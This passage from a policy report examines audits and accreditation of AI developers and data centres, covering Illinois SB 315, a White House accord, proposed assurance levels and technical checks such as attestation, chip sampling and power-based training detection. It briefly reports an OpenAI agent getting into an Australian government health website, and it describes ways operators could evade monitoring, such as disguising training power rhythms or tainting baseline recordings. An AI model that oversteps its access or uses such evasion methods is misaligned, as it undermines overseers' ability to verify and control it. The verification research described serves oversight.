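The company also decides which models need SL5 protection and which parts of ICD 705 apply, depending on whether it is worried only about theft or also about sabotage. It clears its own staff, although Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough for this level of threat. A security officer could therefore honestly accredit a site against a narrow set of rules, and a customer who heard only that the site had "SL5 accreditation" would assume it had met a broader set.

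The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also relied on self-assessment, but King and Lenox could check its results against the emissions that plants reported to the government. No comparable public data exist on attempts to steal model weights, so a self-accreditation scheme for AI could fail for years without anyone being able to show it.

RAND has outlined several ways to get AI companies to comply with security standards. One is self-regulation with government help, which is close to what the overlay offers now. Another is an industry consortium that certifies companies, which would be closer to INPO. The government could also enforce standards on developers of high-risk models, or authorise developers to supply federal agencies, much as FedRAMP does for cloud services.

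An independent accreditor could work with the overlay without replacing the security officer's decision. The officer would sign first, and the accreditor would then check the evidence, including the company's reasons for leaving out parts of ICD 705. The accreditor should also publish these omissions, at least in general terms, so that customers know what the status covers.

The overlay's access rules already let outside visitors without the highest clearance enter a Red Zone if someone with that clearance escorts them continuously and the company logs what they do. Inspectors would have to leave their phones and cameras outside, and would need the company's permission to connect any test equipment. An escort could steer them away from a problem, so they would need the right to choose which doors to open and which racks to examine.

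## The AI audit schemes of 2026 and what they reach of the infrastructure

While security specialists drafted requirements for buildings and machines, others designed audits of the companies that develop AI models. In 2026 Illinois made such audits compulsory for the largest developers, and six companies told the White House they would work with outside auditors. A developer's auditors need to know something about the data centres where it trains and serves its models, but most of the new schemes don't require them to visit one.

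### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed design is the one Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. They want auditors to judge a developer as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, a company may protect its public service well but leave its training machines and stored weights exposed. It may also have sent a customised model to a customer's own data centre. The auditor therefore must examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions.

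The *AI Assurance Level* (AAL) determines how deeply the auditor looks. It describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Evidence about hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Output from several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | The company's statements about training |
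| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' internals, samples of training logs, internal documents, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Records of how the company allocates computing power |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, and any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Detailed accounts of computing use, with cryptographic proof of where the data came from |
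| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, with several independent audit teams | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Short-notice visits to facilities, signed reports from the hardware, destructive tests of sample hardware |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI (systems no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

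If a developer secretly trained a model, auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 would probably not find out. At AAL-3 they should detect a major training run, and at AAL-4 even a fairly small one. The levels that Brundage and colleagues recommend for now therefore depend on the developer being honest about what its machines are doing.

Only AAL-4 explicitly includes visits to physical facilities, although an AAL-3 auditor could presumably insist on one. AAL-4 is difficult because it is meant to catch a company that is trying hard to cheat, with enough certainty that the United States and China could rely on it to verify an agreement. Site visits themselves are feasible, as INPO has sent teams into nuclear plants for decades. An accreditor checking something narrower, such as whether a site isolates its management plane, could therefore start much sooner.

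### Accounting for the machines

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for auditors to examine hardware. Someone with physical or remote access to the machines might steal or alter a model, and a company's use of its machines can reveal unannounced training runs or deployments.

The second kind of check is *compute accounting*. The auditor works out how much computing the company's hardware could have done, then compares this with the work the company says it did. For example, 10,000 accelerators running for 30 days provide 7.2 million accelerator-hours. If the company's records explain 96% of them, 288,000 hours are unexplained, equivalent to 400 accelerators running all month. The hardware may have been idle or broken during those hours, or it may have been training something the auditor doesn't know about.

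A gap like this could mean that the company is hiding something or doesn't know what its own staff are doing, and both are worth investigating. But Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically challenging, and expect auditors at the lower levels to take most claims about computing on trust.

The method also needs a reliable total. If a developer rents machines from several operators and leaves one out, its accounts can still balance. A facility accreditor could count the accelerators at each site and record who rents them, which would give the developer's auditor a figure that the developer didn't supply.

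### What stands in the way of the top two levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 was infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies, governments and philanthropists soon invested heavily in the methods.

The auditor has to be confident that nothing important is missing from what the company provides, which is much harder than checking the material itself. Someone can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and switching off one safety feature can take seconds. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying rewards to whistleblowers and using "proof of training", a family of techniques for showing which computation produced a given model. These techniques are still at the research stage for the largest models.

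Much of the evidence is also too sensitive to give to auditors. One solution is to run the auditor's tests inside a protected part of a chip, so that the company can't see the tests and the auditor can't copy the model. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use. A simpler solution is to vet auditors carefully and give each only part of the information.

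Finally, an AI company can change its systems as soon as an audit ends. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which the auditor specifies the conditions a certificate depends on, and the certificate is no longer valid when one of them changes. There is no agreement yet on how big a change should count.

### Who would audit the auditors

The overseer proposed by Brundage and colleagues would set standards for auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or refer serious violations for enforcement. One way to inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access, much like the validation surveys of American hospitals. Many of the overseer's board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to keep AI companies and auditors from taking it over. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that no single government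 controlled the overseer.

A separate accreditation programme would test the auditors' skills. Individuals would start with a basic qualification and could add specialties such as information security or biosecurity. Firms would earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality controls. Brundage and colleagues hope to recruit academics, including graduate students, because there are few disinterested experts.

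The specialties that Brundage and colleagues suggest don't include data centre engineering or physical security. An audit firm could therefore hold every proposed endorsement without employing anyone who can inspect a cooling system or a server's management controller. Lead auditors could subcontract this work, and Brundage and colleagues expect them to use subcontractors for many subjects.

Brundage and colleagues also doubt that customers alone will create enough demand for audits. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't prioritize selling to businesses or even releasing products. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, with stronger requirements in fields such as health and defence. Since January, most of the pressure for audits has come from other sources.

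### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* commit each company to four things:

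1. Monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses the same thing.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this.

The external auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". This test is useful, but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it designs weak controls and they work as designed, an auditor could truthfully report that they are operating as intended.

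None of the four commitments mentions data centres or the protection of model weights. The closest is a promise that models won't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Keeping that promise depends partly on how well the company isolates the machines the models run on. An auditor might examine that isolation on site, but the accord doesn't require it.

The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method either, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. In the subtitle of *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably benefit from stricter rules about who can do this work, but the question is a good one because the four commitments don't include an overseer.

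### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is binding. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers, and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In July, DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits.

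The audits start on 1 January 2028. They apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Each of these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor must have relevant experience, but nobody accredits auditors or checks their work.

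The plan must describe how the developer protects its unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. This requirement is the part of the law closest to the infrastructure, but it sets no minimum level of protection. The auditor will therefore mostly check whether the developer does what it said it would, which may lead a cautious developer to promise less.

The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. "On-premise review" in this law is a way of protecting documents, not an inspection of the premises. An auditor could argue that seeing the server hall is necessary, but the law doesn't expressly provide for that.

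The Act is also a law about developers, and a company that only rents out accelerators is probably not a developer under it, so the auditor has no clear right to enter that company's building. The auditor would have to rely on the operator's own reports and certificates, which can have gaps because of carve-outs and inherited controls.

The law counts unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. Other parts of the definition might cover a theft that leads to a catastrophe, but a developer that finds that someone has copied a checkpoint may have no duty under this law to tell the state.

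According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them. The maximum first fine is therefore about the same as Brundage and colleagues' estimate for one AAL-2 audit. An Illinois audit could cost less, since it mainly checks compliance with a plan, and a large developer would probably worry more about publicity than the fine.

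### Proposals elsewhere

Two members of Congress have circulated a draft of the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee the private organisations that audit large developers. The Act would provide the overseer that Illinois lacks. DLA Piper reports that Virginia has ordered its officials to study a similar arrangement. If Congress passed such a law, developers might not need two audits, because Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules it considers at least as strict as its own.

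Under SB 813, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, private bodies designated by the state would certify AI developers that volunteered. Early versions also offered those developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, introduced in California the same year, would make AI auditors register with the state and would let people report misconduct by them. Neither bill is about inspecting data centres.

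Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would make frontier AI companies maintain security controls, report incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models. A new regulator would enforce these duties. The announcement came after an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. The government has not published a draft law or decided which companies the law would cover, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). "Security controls across all stages of development and deployment" could include the data centre, depending on how the government writes the law.

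### The developers' own plans

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

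SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, and set the qualifications for independent auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Some of its planners also want SAFA to test models itself, because they think CAISI, the government's testing centre, has too few resources. None of the reported functions involves inspecting data centres, but SAFA could later add qualifications for auditors who inspect them.

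SAFA is modeled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). But FINRA answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies wanted federal oversight too, but the White House told them to reach agreement within the industry first, and they now plan to go ahead without that oversight. SAFA would then be more like INPO without the NRC, and companies due for audits would help decide who is qualified to audit them.

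Rivals may not accept SAFA's standards. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Meta and many developers of openly available models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, and that some people in the industry fear SAFA could become a barrier to competitors. It also reports that the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private body, which stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected.

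A second idea is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. In an essay in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving third-party evaluators permanent access so they could verify safety measures. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his call for a slower pace of development, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators on its own and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same.

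Embedded evaluators would avoid one of the main weaknesses of periodic audits, which is that a company can prepare for them. The NRC's inspectors at nuclear plants have the same advantage, but they work for the government, and a utility can't end their access. An embedded evaluator's independence will depend on who pays, who can end the contract, and whether the evaluator can see the machines' records as well as talk to the staff.

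### Who pays, and what evaluators may see and publish

Most outside evaluators work under private contracts they negotiate with the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. Sometimes the public never learns who the evaluator was. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements, which is some progress.

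Evaluators have responded with their own standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1. It requires them to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the results. Illinois also bars such payment, and it forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other.

These rules are sensible, but Illinois lets developers choose their auditors, and as in Gujarat, an auditor may still be lenient with a client that can hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and would require someone other than the developer to pay for AAL-3 audits. They also wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but neither Illinois nor the White House accord provides an alternative.

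Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees. If an auditor's only clients were the six companies that signed the accord, and all paid the same, each would supply almost 17%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. An audit firm could also look for other clients, and a facility accreditor might find this easier because data centres need inspections for many reasons besides AI.

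Another difficulty is that many people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclose it. Some of the paper's listed authors work at organisations that assess AI or sell assurance, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they may benefit if demand for audits grows. For this reason, the proposal to protect auditors from some lawsuits also deserves scrutiny. Without that protection, small audit firms might refuse to examine the riskiest systems, but patients with PIP implants got compensation only because they could sue the certifier.

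Developers worry most about secrets. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while the public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. In Illinois, the developer publishes the report after making its own redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. State officials receive the same redacted version, so they may never see details of how a developer protects its data centres, which it could remove on cybersecurity grounds. Hospital accreditors, by contrast, must give CMS their reports on request.

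Some critics object to cooperation between the developers. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could agree on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while they lobby for new regulations. His concern could also apply to data centres. If the largest developers jointly refused to rent from unaccredited sites, they would put strong pressure on operators to improve security but might also drive smaller operators out of the market.

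### Which schemes reach a building

Another scheme, AIUC-1, assesses AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The AI Underwriting Company introduced it in 2025 and links it to insurance. An auditor tests the agent and examines the seller's safeguards. The seller may rent both the model and the machines, so a customer learns little about the data centre from the certificate.

| Scheme | Legal force and status in late 2026 | Inspects a facility? | Inspects a developer? | Tests a model? |
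|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits | Proposal; early pilots at AAL-1 | Not required | Partly at AAL-1, more broadly at AAL-2 | Yes |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits | Proposal; not feasible when published | Explicitly at AAL-4 | Yes | Yes |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed 29 September | Not required | Yes, its controls | Left to the company and auditor |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding; audits start in 2028 | Not required | Yes | Not required |
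| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary pledges | Depends on their access | Yes | Depends on their access |
| SAFA | Reported plan | No reported plan to | Would set auditors' qualifications | Undecided |
| AIUC-1 | Voluntary standard | No | Yes, the seller of an agent | Yes, as part of an agent |
| Australian standards | Announced; no draft law | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| Validated end users | US export rule from 2024 | Yes | No | No |

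A government agency runs the last scheme in the table, which starts with the data centre. American companies need a licence to export advanced AI chips to many countries. In autumn 2024 the US Commerce Department began letting data centres in some of those countries apply to become *validated end users*, which could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

An applicant had to describe its physical security, computer security and customers, and accept on-site reviews by American officials. A committee from several government departments decided whether to approve it. Approval applied to particular sites and the government could withdraw it, much like hospital accreditation but with no private accreditor. American policy on chip exports has changed several times since, so the scheme may not work the same way now.

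It shows that operators' need for chips could give them a strong commercial reason to let inspectors in. But the officials' main concern was that chips or computing power might reach America's adversaries, so they would ask who the customers were but not necessarily how many administrators could copy a tenant's checkpoint. The scheme also covered only sites abroad. A data centre in Virginia doesn't need an export licence, so export licensing gives the government no way to inspect the American sites where many of the most valuable models are trained.

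## What an inspector can verify in a training or serving facility

Once inside a data centre, an accreditor's inspectors can examine the walls and doors, watch how guards check badges, and follow the cables to where they leave the building. They can read the serial numbers on the servers. They can also ask an administrator to try something the rules forbid, and the night shift what happens when a badge reader breaks.

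A rack of accelerators looks much the same whether it is training a model, serving one or simulating the climate. Inspectors can't see which code is running or which model's weights are in memory. They also can't see whether someone copied a checkpoint last month, because copying leaves the original in place. To check these things, they need measurements or records from the machines, and some way of knowing that nobody has falsified them.

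### How many machines to check

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that inspectors pick AI chips at random from an owner's stock. The inspectors would compare each chip's serial number with the records, read a log of what the chip had been doing, and look for signs of physical tampering. Shavit wanted to verify compliance with rules on training, including between rival countries, but an accreditor would face the same sampling problem.

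Suppose someone has altered 100 of a site's 100,000 accelerators, for example by installing unauthorised firmware. If inspectors check *s* devices at random, each altered device has a probability of 1 − *s*/100,000 of going unchecked, and the probability that all 100 go unchecked is about (1 − *s*/100,000)^100. For a 95% chance of checking at least one altered device, the inspectors need to check about 3,000 devices. If only 10 devices are altered, they need to check about 26,000.

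| Altered devices among 100,000 | Checks needed if a check always recognises an altered device | Checks needed if it recognises half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 600 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 5,900 |
| 10 | 26,000 | 52,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 | Impossible |

The middle column makes the strong assumption that inspectors will recognise an altered device when they check it. Reading a serial number won't reveal malicious firmware, and a skilled attacker will try to make an altered device pass whatever test the inspectors use. Checking all 100,000 devices won't help if the test can't detect any of the altered ones.

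Checking even a small sample of chips takes a lot of work. Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if operators bring them to a central location. At that rate, a team the size of INPO's, with about 20 people on site for two weeks, might check 800. In a facility with about 100,000 chips, that sample would have about a 55% chance of including at least one altered chip if 100 had been altered, and about an 8% chance if only 10 had.

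The number of devices an attacker must alter depends on the attacker's goal. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that breaking rules on AI development would take many compromised chips, while extracting a powerful model might take only one. Random sampling is therefore better suited to detecting a large secret training run than to detecting model theft.

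By Shavit's figures, inspectors would need to sample about 770 chips a year from a stock of 100,000 to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of roughly 10^25 calculations within a month of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, they would need to sample about 24,300 a year, because ten or so modern chips could complete it in a year. These figures assume that every chip occasionally logs a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that such logging was one to five years away.

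Some alterations are visible only under a microscope. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international body test about 1 in 1,000 security devices as they leave the factory and take detailed images of their circuits. This would have a 63% chance of catching a batch with 1,000 compromised devices. An accreditor can't realistically do this to chips that customers are using, so it would have to rely on tests that someone else had already done.

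In the management plane, inspectors may be able to examine every server, because a large site has far fewer management servers than accelerators. They can then limit random sampling to the remaining hardware.

### A limit on outgoing data

The SL5 overlay includes a physical limit on outgoing data. A slow enough link can make stealing a one-terabyte model take months instead of hours, so checking such a limit is among the most useful things an inspector can do on a visit.

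A limit on how fast data can leave a facility works even if the inspector knows nothing about the attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no thief can have taken more than that. To verify the limit, an inspector would trace every outgoing cable and radio link, confirm that each passes through the limiting device, and time the transfer of a large dummy file. The device should limit the rate in hardware, because an attacker who controls the management plane could change a software setting.

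If an inspector misses one cable that carries data out of the facility, the certified limit on outbound network traffic will not hold. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a disk, so the facility needs to search bags at the door. The same inspection team can observe those searches.

Setting a limit on outgoing data is harder at serving sites, because customers need that data. One megabit per second carries about 20,000 words of plain text each second, enough for 500 people at once at 40 words a second each, but a popular chatbot needs much more. Ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so operators could compress their answers and set a tighter limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also outlines a system in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full reply for the customer.

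*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data. The paper also recommends that serving machines send only messages that match an incoming request. An inspector could test that rule by trying to send an unrequested message from a serving machine.

### Remote attestation

*Remote attestation* lets a machine prove to an outsider which software it started with. The outsider could be an accreditor or a tenant about to load its weights. The process below follows Ruiloba Portilla's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (2025), except for the random number in the second step, which is a common precaution.

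1. **Measurement.** When the machine starts, a small piece of trusted code computes a fingerprint of the next piece of software before running it. That software does the same for the one after it, and so on. The machine stores the fingerprints where later software can't rewrite them.
2. **Challenge.** The outsider sends a random number, so that the machine can't answer with an old report.
3. **Signature.** The hardware signs the fingerprints and the random number with a private key that never leaves it.
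4. **Comparison.** A verifier uses the manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature came from genuine hardware. It then compares the fingerprints with reference values that the makers of the hardware and software have published.
5. **Verdict.** If everything matches, the outsider can release the weights or the key that decrypts them. If not, it refuses.

An AI server needs more than one attestation report. On servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the main processor reports on the software and the accelerator reports on itself, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The accelerator releases the keys for an encrypted session only after both reports pass. The links between accelerators in the same system are also encrypted, so tapping the cable between two of them should not expose readable data.

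Attestation largely removes the sampling problem for the software it covers. An accreditor could require a daily report from all 100,000 accelerators, whereas a visiting team would struggle to examine 1,000 by hand. With those reports, the accreditor could detect the wrong firmware on one machine almost as easily as on 100.

But a matching fingerprint shows only that the machine started with the expected software. If that software has a security flaw, every machine running it will still pass. An attacker who breaks in while the machine is running may not change the fingerprint. Unless the measurements cover the weights, the report also doesn't show which model the machine has loaded. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training, calls attestation an important but incomplete boundary of trust for similar reasons.

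The report doesn't show where the machine is either, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes. A dishonest operator could forward the accreditor's request to a clean machine in another building. Trust in the report also depends on the manufacturer keeping its keys safe, because anyone who obtains a chip's private key can forge its reports.

For an accreditor, the most important weakness of this technology is its vulnerability to physical attack. Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated commercial versions of it. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the technology mainly protects against hostile software, and manufacturers have accepted weaker physical protection in return for speed. The survey concludes that someone must evaluate the machine's surroundings separately. The operator owns them and can spend months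 alone with the hardware.

Site inspection and attestation therefore depend on each other. Attestation gives the accreditor information about software that inspectors can't see, on every machine and between visits. Inspectors can establish that unauthorized people can't reach the machines, that the seals are intact and that the machines are where the operator says they are. Shavit argues that most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that would be very hard to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging.

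An accreditor could record each machine's serial number and public key during a visit, then accept reports only from machines on that list. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) suggests also linking the reports to tamper-evident cameras and door controls that outsiders can check. Many of the parts exist, but Aarne points out that nobody has standardised them, so a practice standard can't yet simply refer to them.

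### Accounting for the computing

A machine can pass attestation and still run something that its operator or tenant hasn't declared. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier has to establish both that the declared work happened as described and that no undeclared work took place. For a single known data centre, compute accounting is meant to establish the second.

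In the earlier example, 288,000 accelerator-hours were missing from the records. If the machines were idle during those hours, they should have drawn little power. A power meter installed and sealed by the accreditor could therefore show whether they were idle, without relying on the operator's logs. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems with this method. One is that a job's expected power use is hard to predict, because software varies a lot in how fully it uses the chips.

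A power meter may also help distinguish training from serving. In large training runs, thousands of accelerators calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Serving has no such rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The detector recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of power data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

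Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways an operator could try to hide the rhythm. The only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each step very widely, which hid up to 73% of the five-minute samples. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, training this way also took roughly two to almost four times as much computing to reach the same result.

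These results come from simulated power data. The detector looks for a rhythm in power use, so work other than training would also set it off if it had a similar cycle. A real site may also have batteries or other equipment that smooths out this rhythm. Inspectors would need to test the detector at the site before relying on it.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used real hardware, but only one Nvidia accelerator and a small model. A sensor on the accelerator's supply cable recorded the current during permitted work, which was answering requests and sitting idle. Software then flagged any current that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

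This method needs no examples of cheating, but the first recording must contain only permitted work. Kimpson found that adding 18 samples of training (90 seconds) to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one form of disguised training. The monitor raised no alarm on permitted work, so there was no sign of the tampering. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the machine runs during the recording, which is another reason to be on site.

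Inspectors could also check a cluster's network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that fingerprints and timestamps everything entering or leaving a cluster. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The gateway is still a schematic design, and it can't reveal a second cluster that the operator didn't declare.

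### Re-running parts of a training run

Suppose a developer claims that it trained a model only on approved data. An inspector could repeat the whole run, but that would cost as much as the original. Shavit instead adapted an earlier method called *proof of learning*, in which the inspector repeats only a few short segments:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records the settings and the order of the data.
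2. The developer gives the inspector fingerprints of these records, which make later changes detectable, much as public certificate logs do.
3. The inspector then picks segments at random.
4. For each segment, the inspector loads the starting checkpoint on a separate machine, repeats the training steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The order matters because a developer who knew which segments the inspector would check could fake all the others. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) show in *SciCheck* that if a developer has fabricated a fraction *s* of the segments and the inspector checks *k* segments, the chance of catching at least one fabrication is about 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. For a 95% chance, the inspector needs to check 29 segments if a tenth are false, but 299 if only one in a hundred is. A small sample is likely to miss a few false segments, just as it is likely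 to miss a few altered accelerators.

The comparison in the last step is hard because two honest runs of the same segment often give slightly different weights. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. The inspector can allow for small differences, but then someone can cheat without being detected by keeping the differences within the allowed range.

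Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the differences by fixing the order of every operation. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes their model, which has 1.6 billion parameters (weights) and whose training steps anyone can repeat exactly, even on a different kind of chip. Fixing the order slows training somewhat. *OVIG* describes exact repetition as difficult to use in training that engineers have optimised for performance, which would include most commercial training.

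In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) studied a case closer to a rented facility, in which a client pays an untrusted provider to fine-tune an existing model. They exactly reproduced 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. But in a 200-step job, ten random checks would have only a 5% chance of hitting a single false step, and a 41% chance of hitting at least one if there were ten.

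Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by focusing checks on steps where the provider's own records looked unusual. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% when the provider had changed the learning rate, a training setting. But when the provider had skipped steps in a way that left the records looking normal, the audit took 38% longer than it would have with random checking. The researchers knew which steps were false when they chose the number of checks, so a real inspector should expect smaller savings.

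In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, re-running the chosen segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the whole check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as training the model again, mostly because the verifier had to do a complete reference run. Their models had at most 500,000 parameters, and no accreditor could afford a reference run for a frontier model. Even without one, someone has to store checkpoints that may take up terabytes each. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% increase in their computing costs much more easily than a 20% increase.

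Re-running also exposes the developer's secrets, since the inspector needs the weights and the data. Shavit proposes using a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, where the inspector learns only whether the test succeeded. Cryptography might eventually make this cluster unnecessary. But proving a full training run cryptographically takes too much computation to be practical, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which instead proves how the finished model performs on the auditor's test. This proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, generating the proof took 131 seconds for the operations the paper covered.

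No one has ruled out forged training records, either. Researchers broke the original proof-of-learning method by constructing false records that passed its checks. Shavit's version has to withstand a developer willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training, and Shavit left the search for a provably secure method to future work. Even perfect re-running would prove only that the declared run was genuine, so the inspector still needs compute accounting to find out whether there was a second, secret run.

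An inspector at a serving facility may want to know whether customers' answers came from the model the developer declared. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a way to check this. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the declared model, and the server records its intermediate choices as it writes each answer. For any answer the auditor selects, the server must then prove that those choices are close enough to what the declared model would have produced. This could catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but it would not detect a company sending the weights somewhere else.

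### Claims and the evidence for them

| Claim | Evidence | What it depends on | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers can't reach the machines | Site visit, cameras, door records | The visit resembles an ordinary day | Usable now |
| The site contains the accelerators the operator lists | Serial numbers of a random sample, and a count | The inspectors see every room | Usable now |
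| Few or no accelerators have altered hardware | Physical checks of a random sample | A check recognises an altered device | Good for large numbers, poor for a handful |
| Machines started with approved software | Remote attestation from every machine | The keys are safe and nobody has tampered with the hardware | Usable on recent hardware |
| The machines that sent those reports are in this building | A list of keys made on site, with seals and cameras | Nobody moves or opens a machine unnoticed | Possible, but without a common standard |
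| Weights can't leave quickly over the network | Tracing cables and timing a test transfer | The inspectors find every link | Usable now, but restrictive for serving |
| Nobody has ever copied a checkpoint | Access and traffic records, which can only support the claim | The records are complete and genuine | No direct proof exists |
| No undeclared training took place | Compute accounting with independent power sensors | Honest reference recordings and a complete count of machines | Research on simulations and single accelerators |
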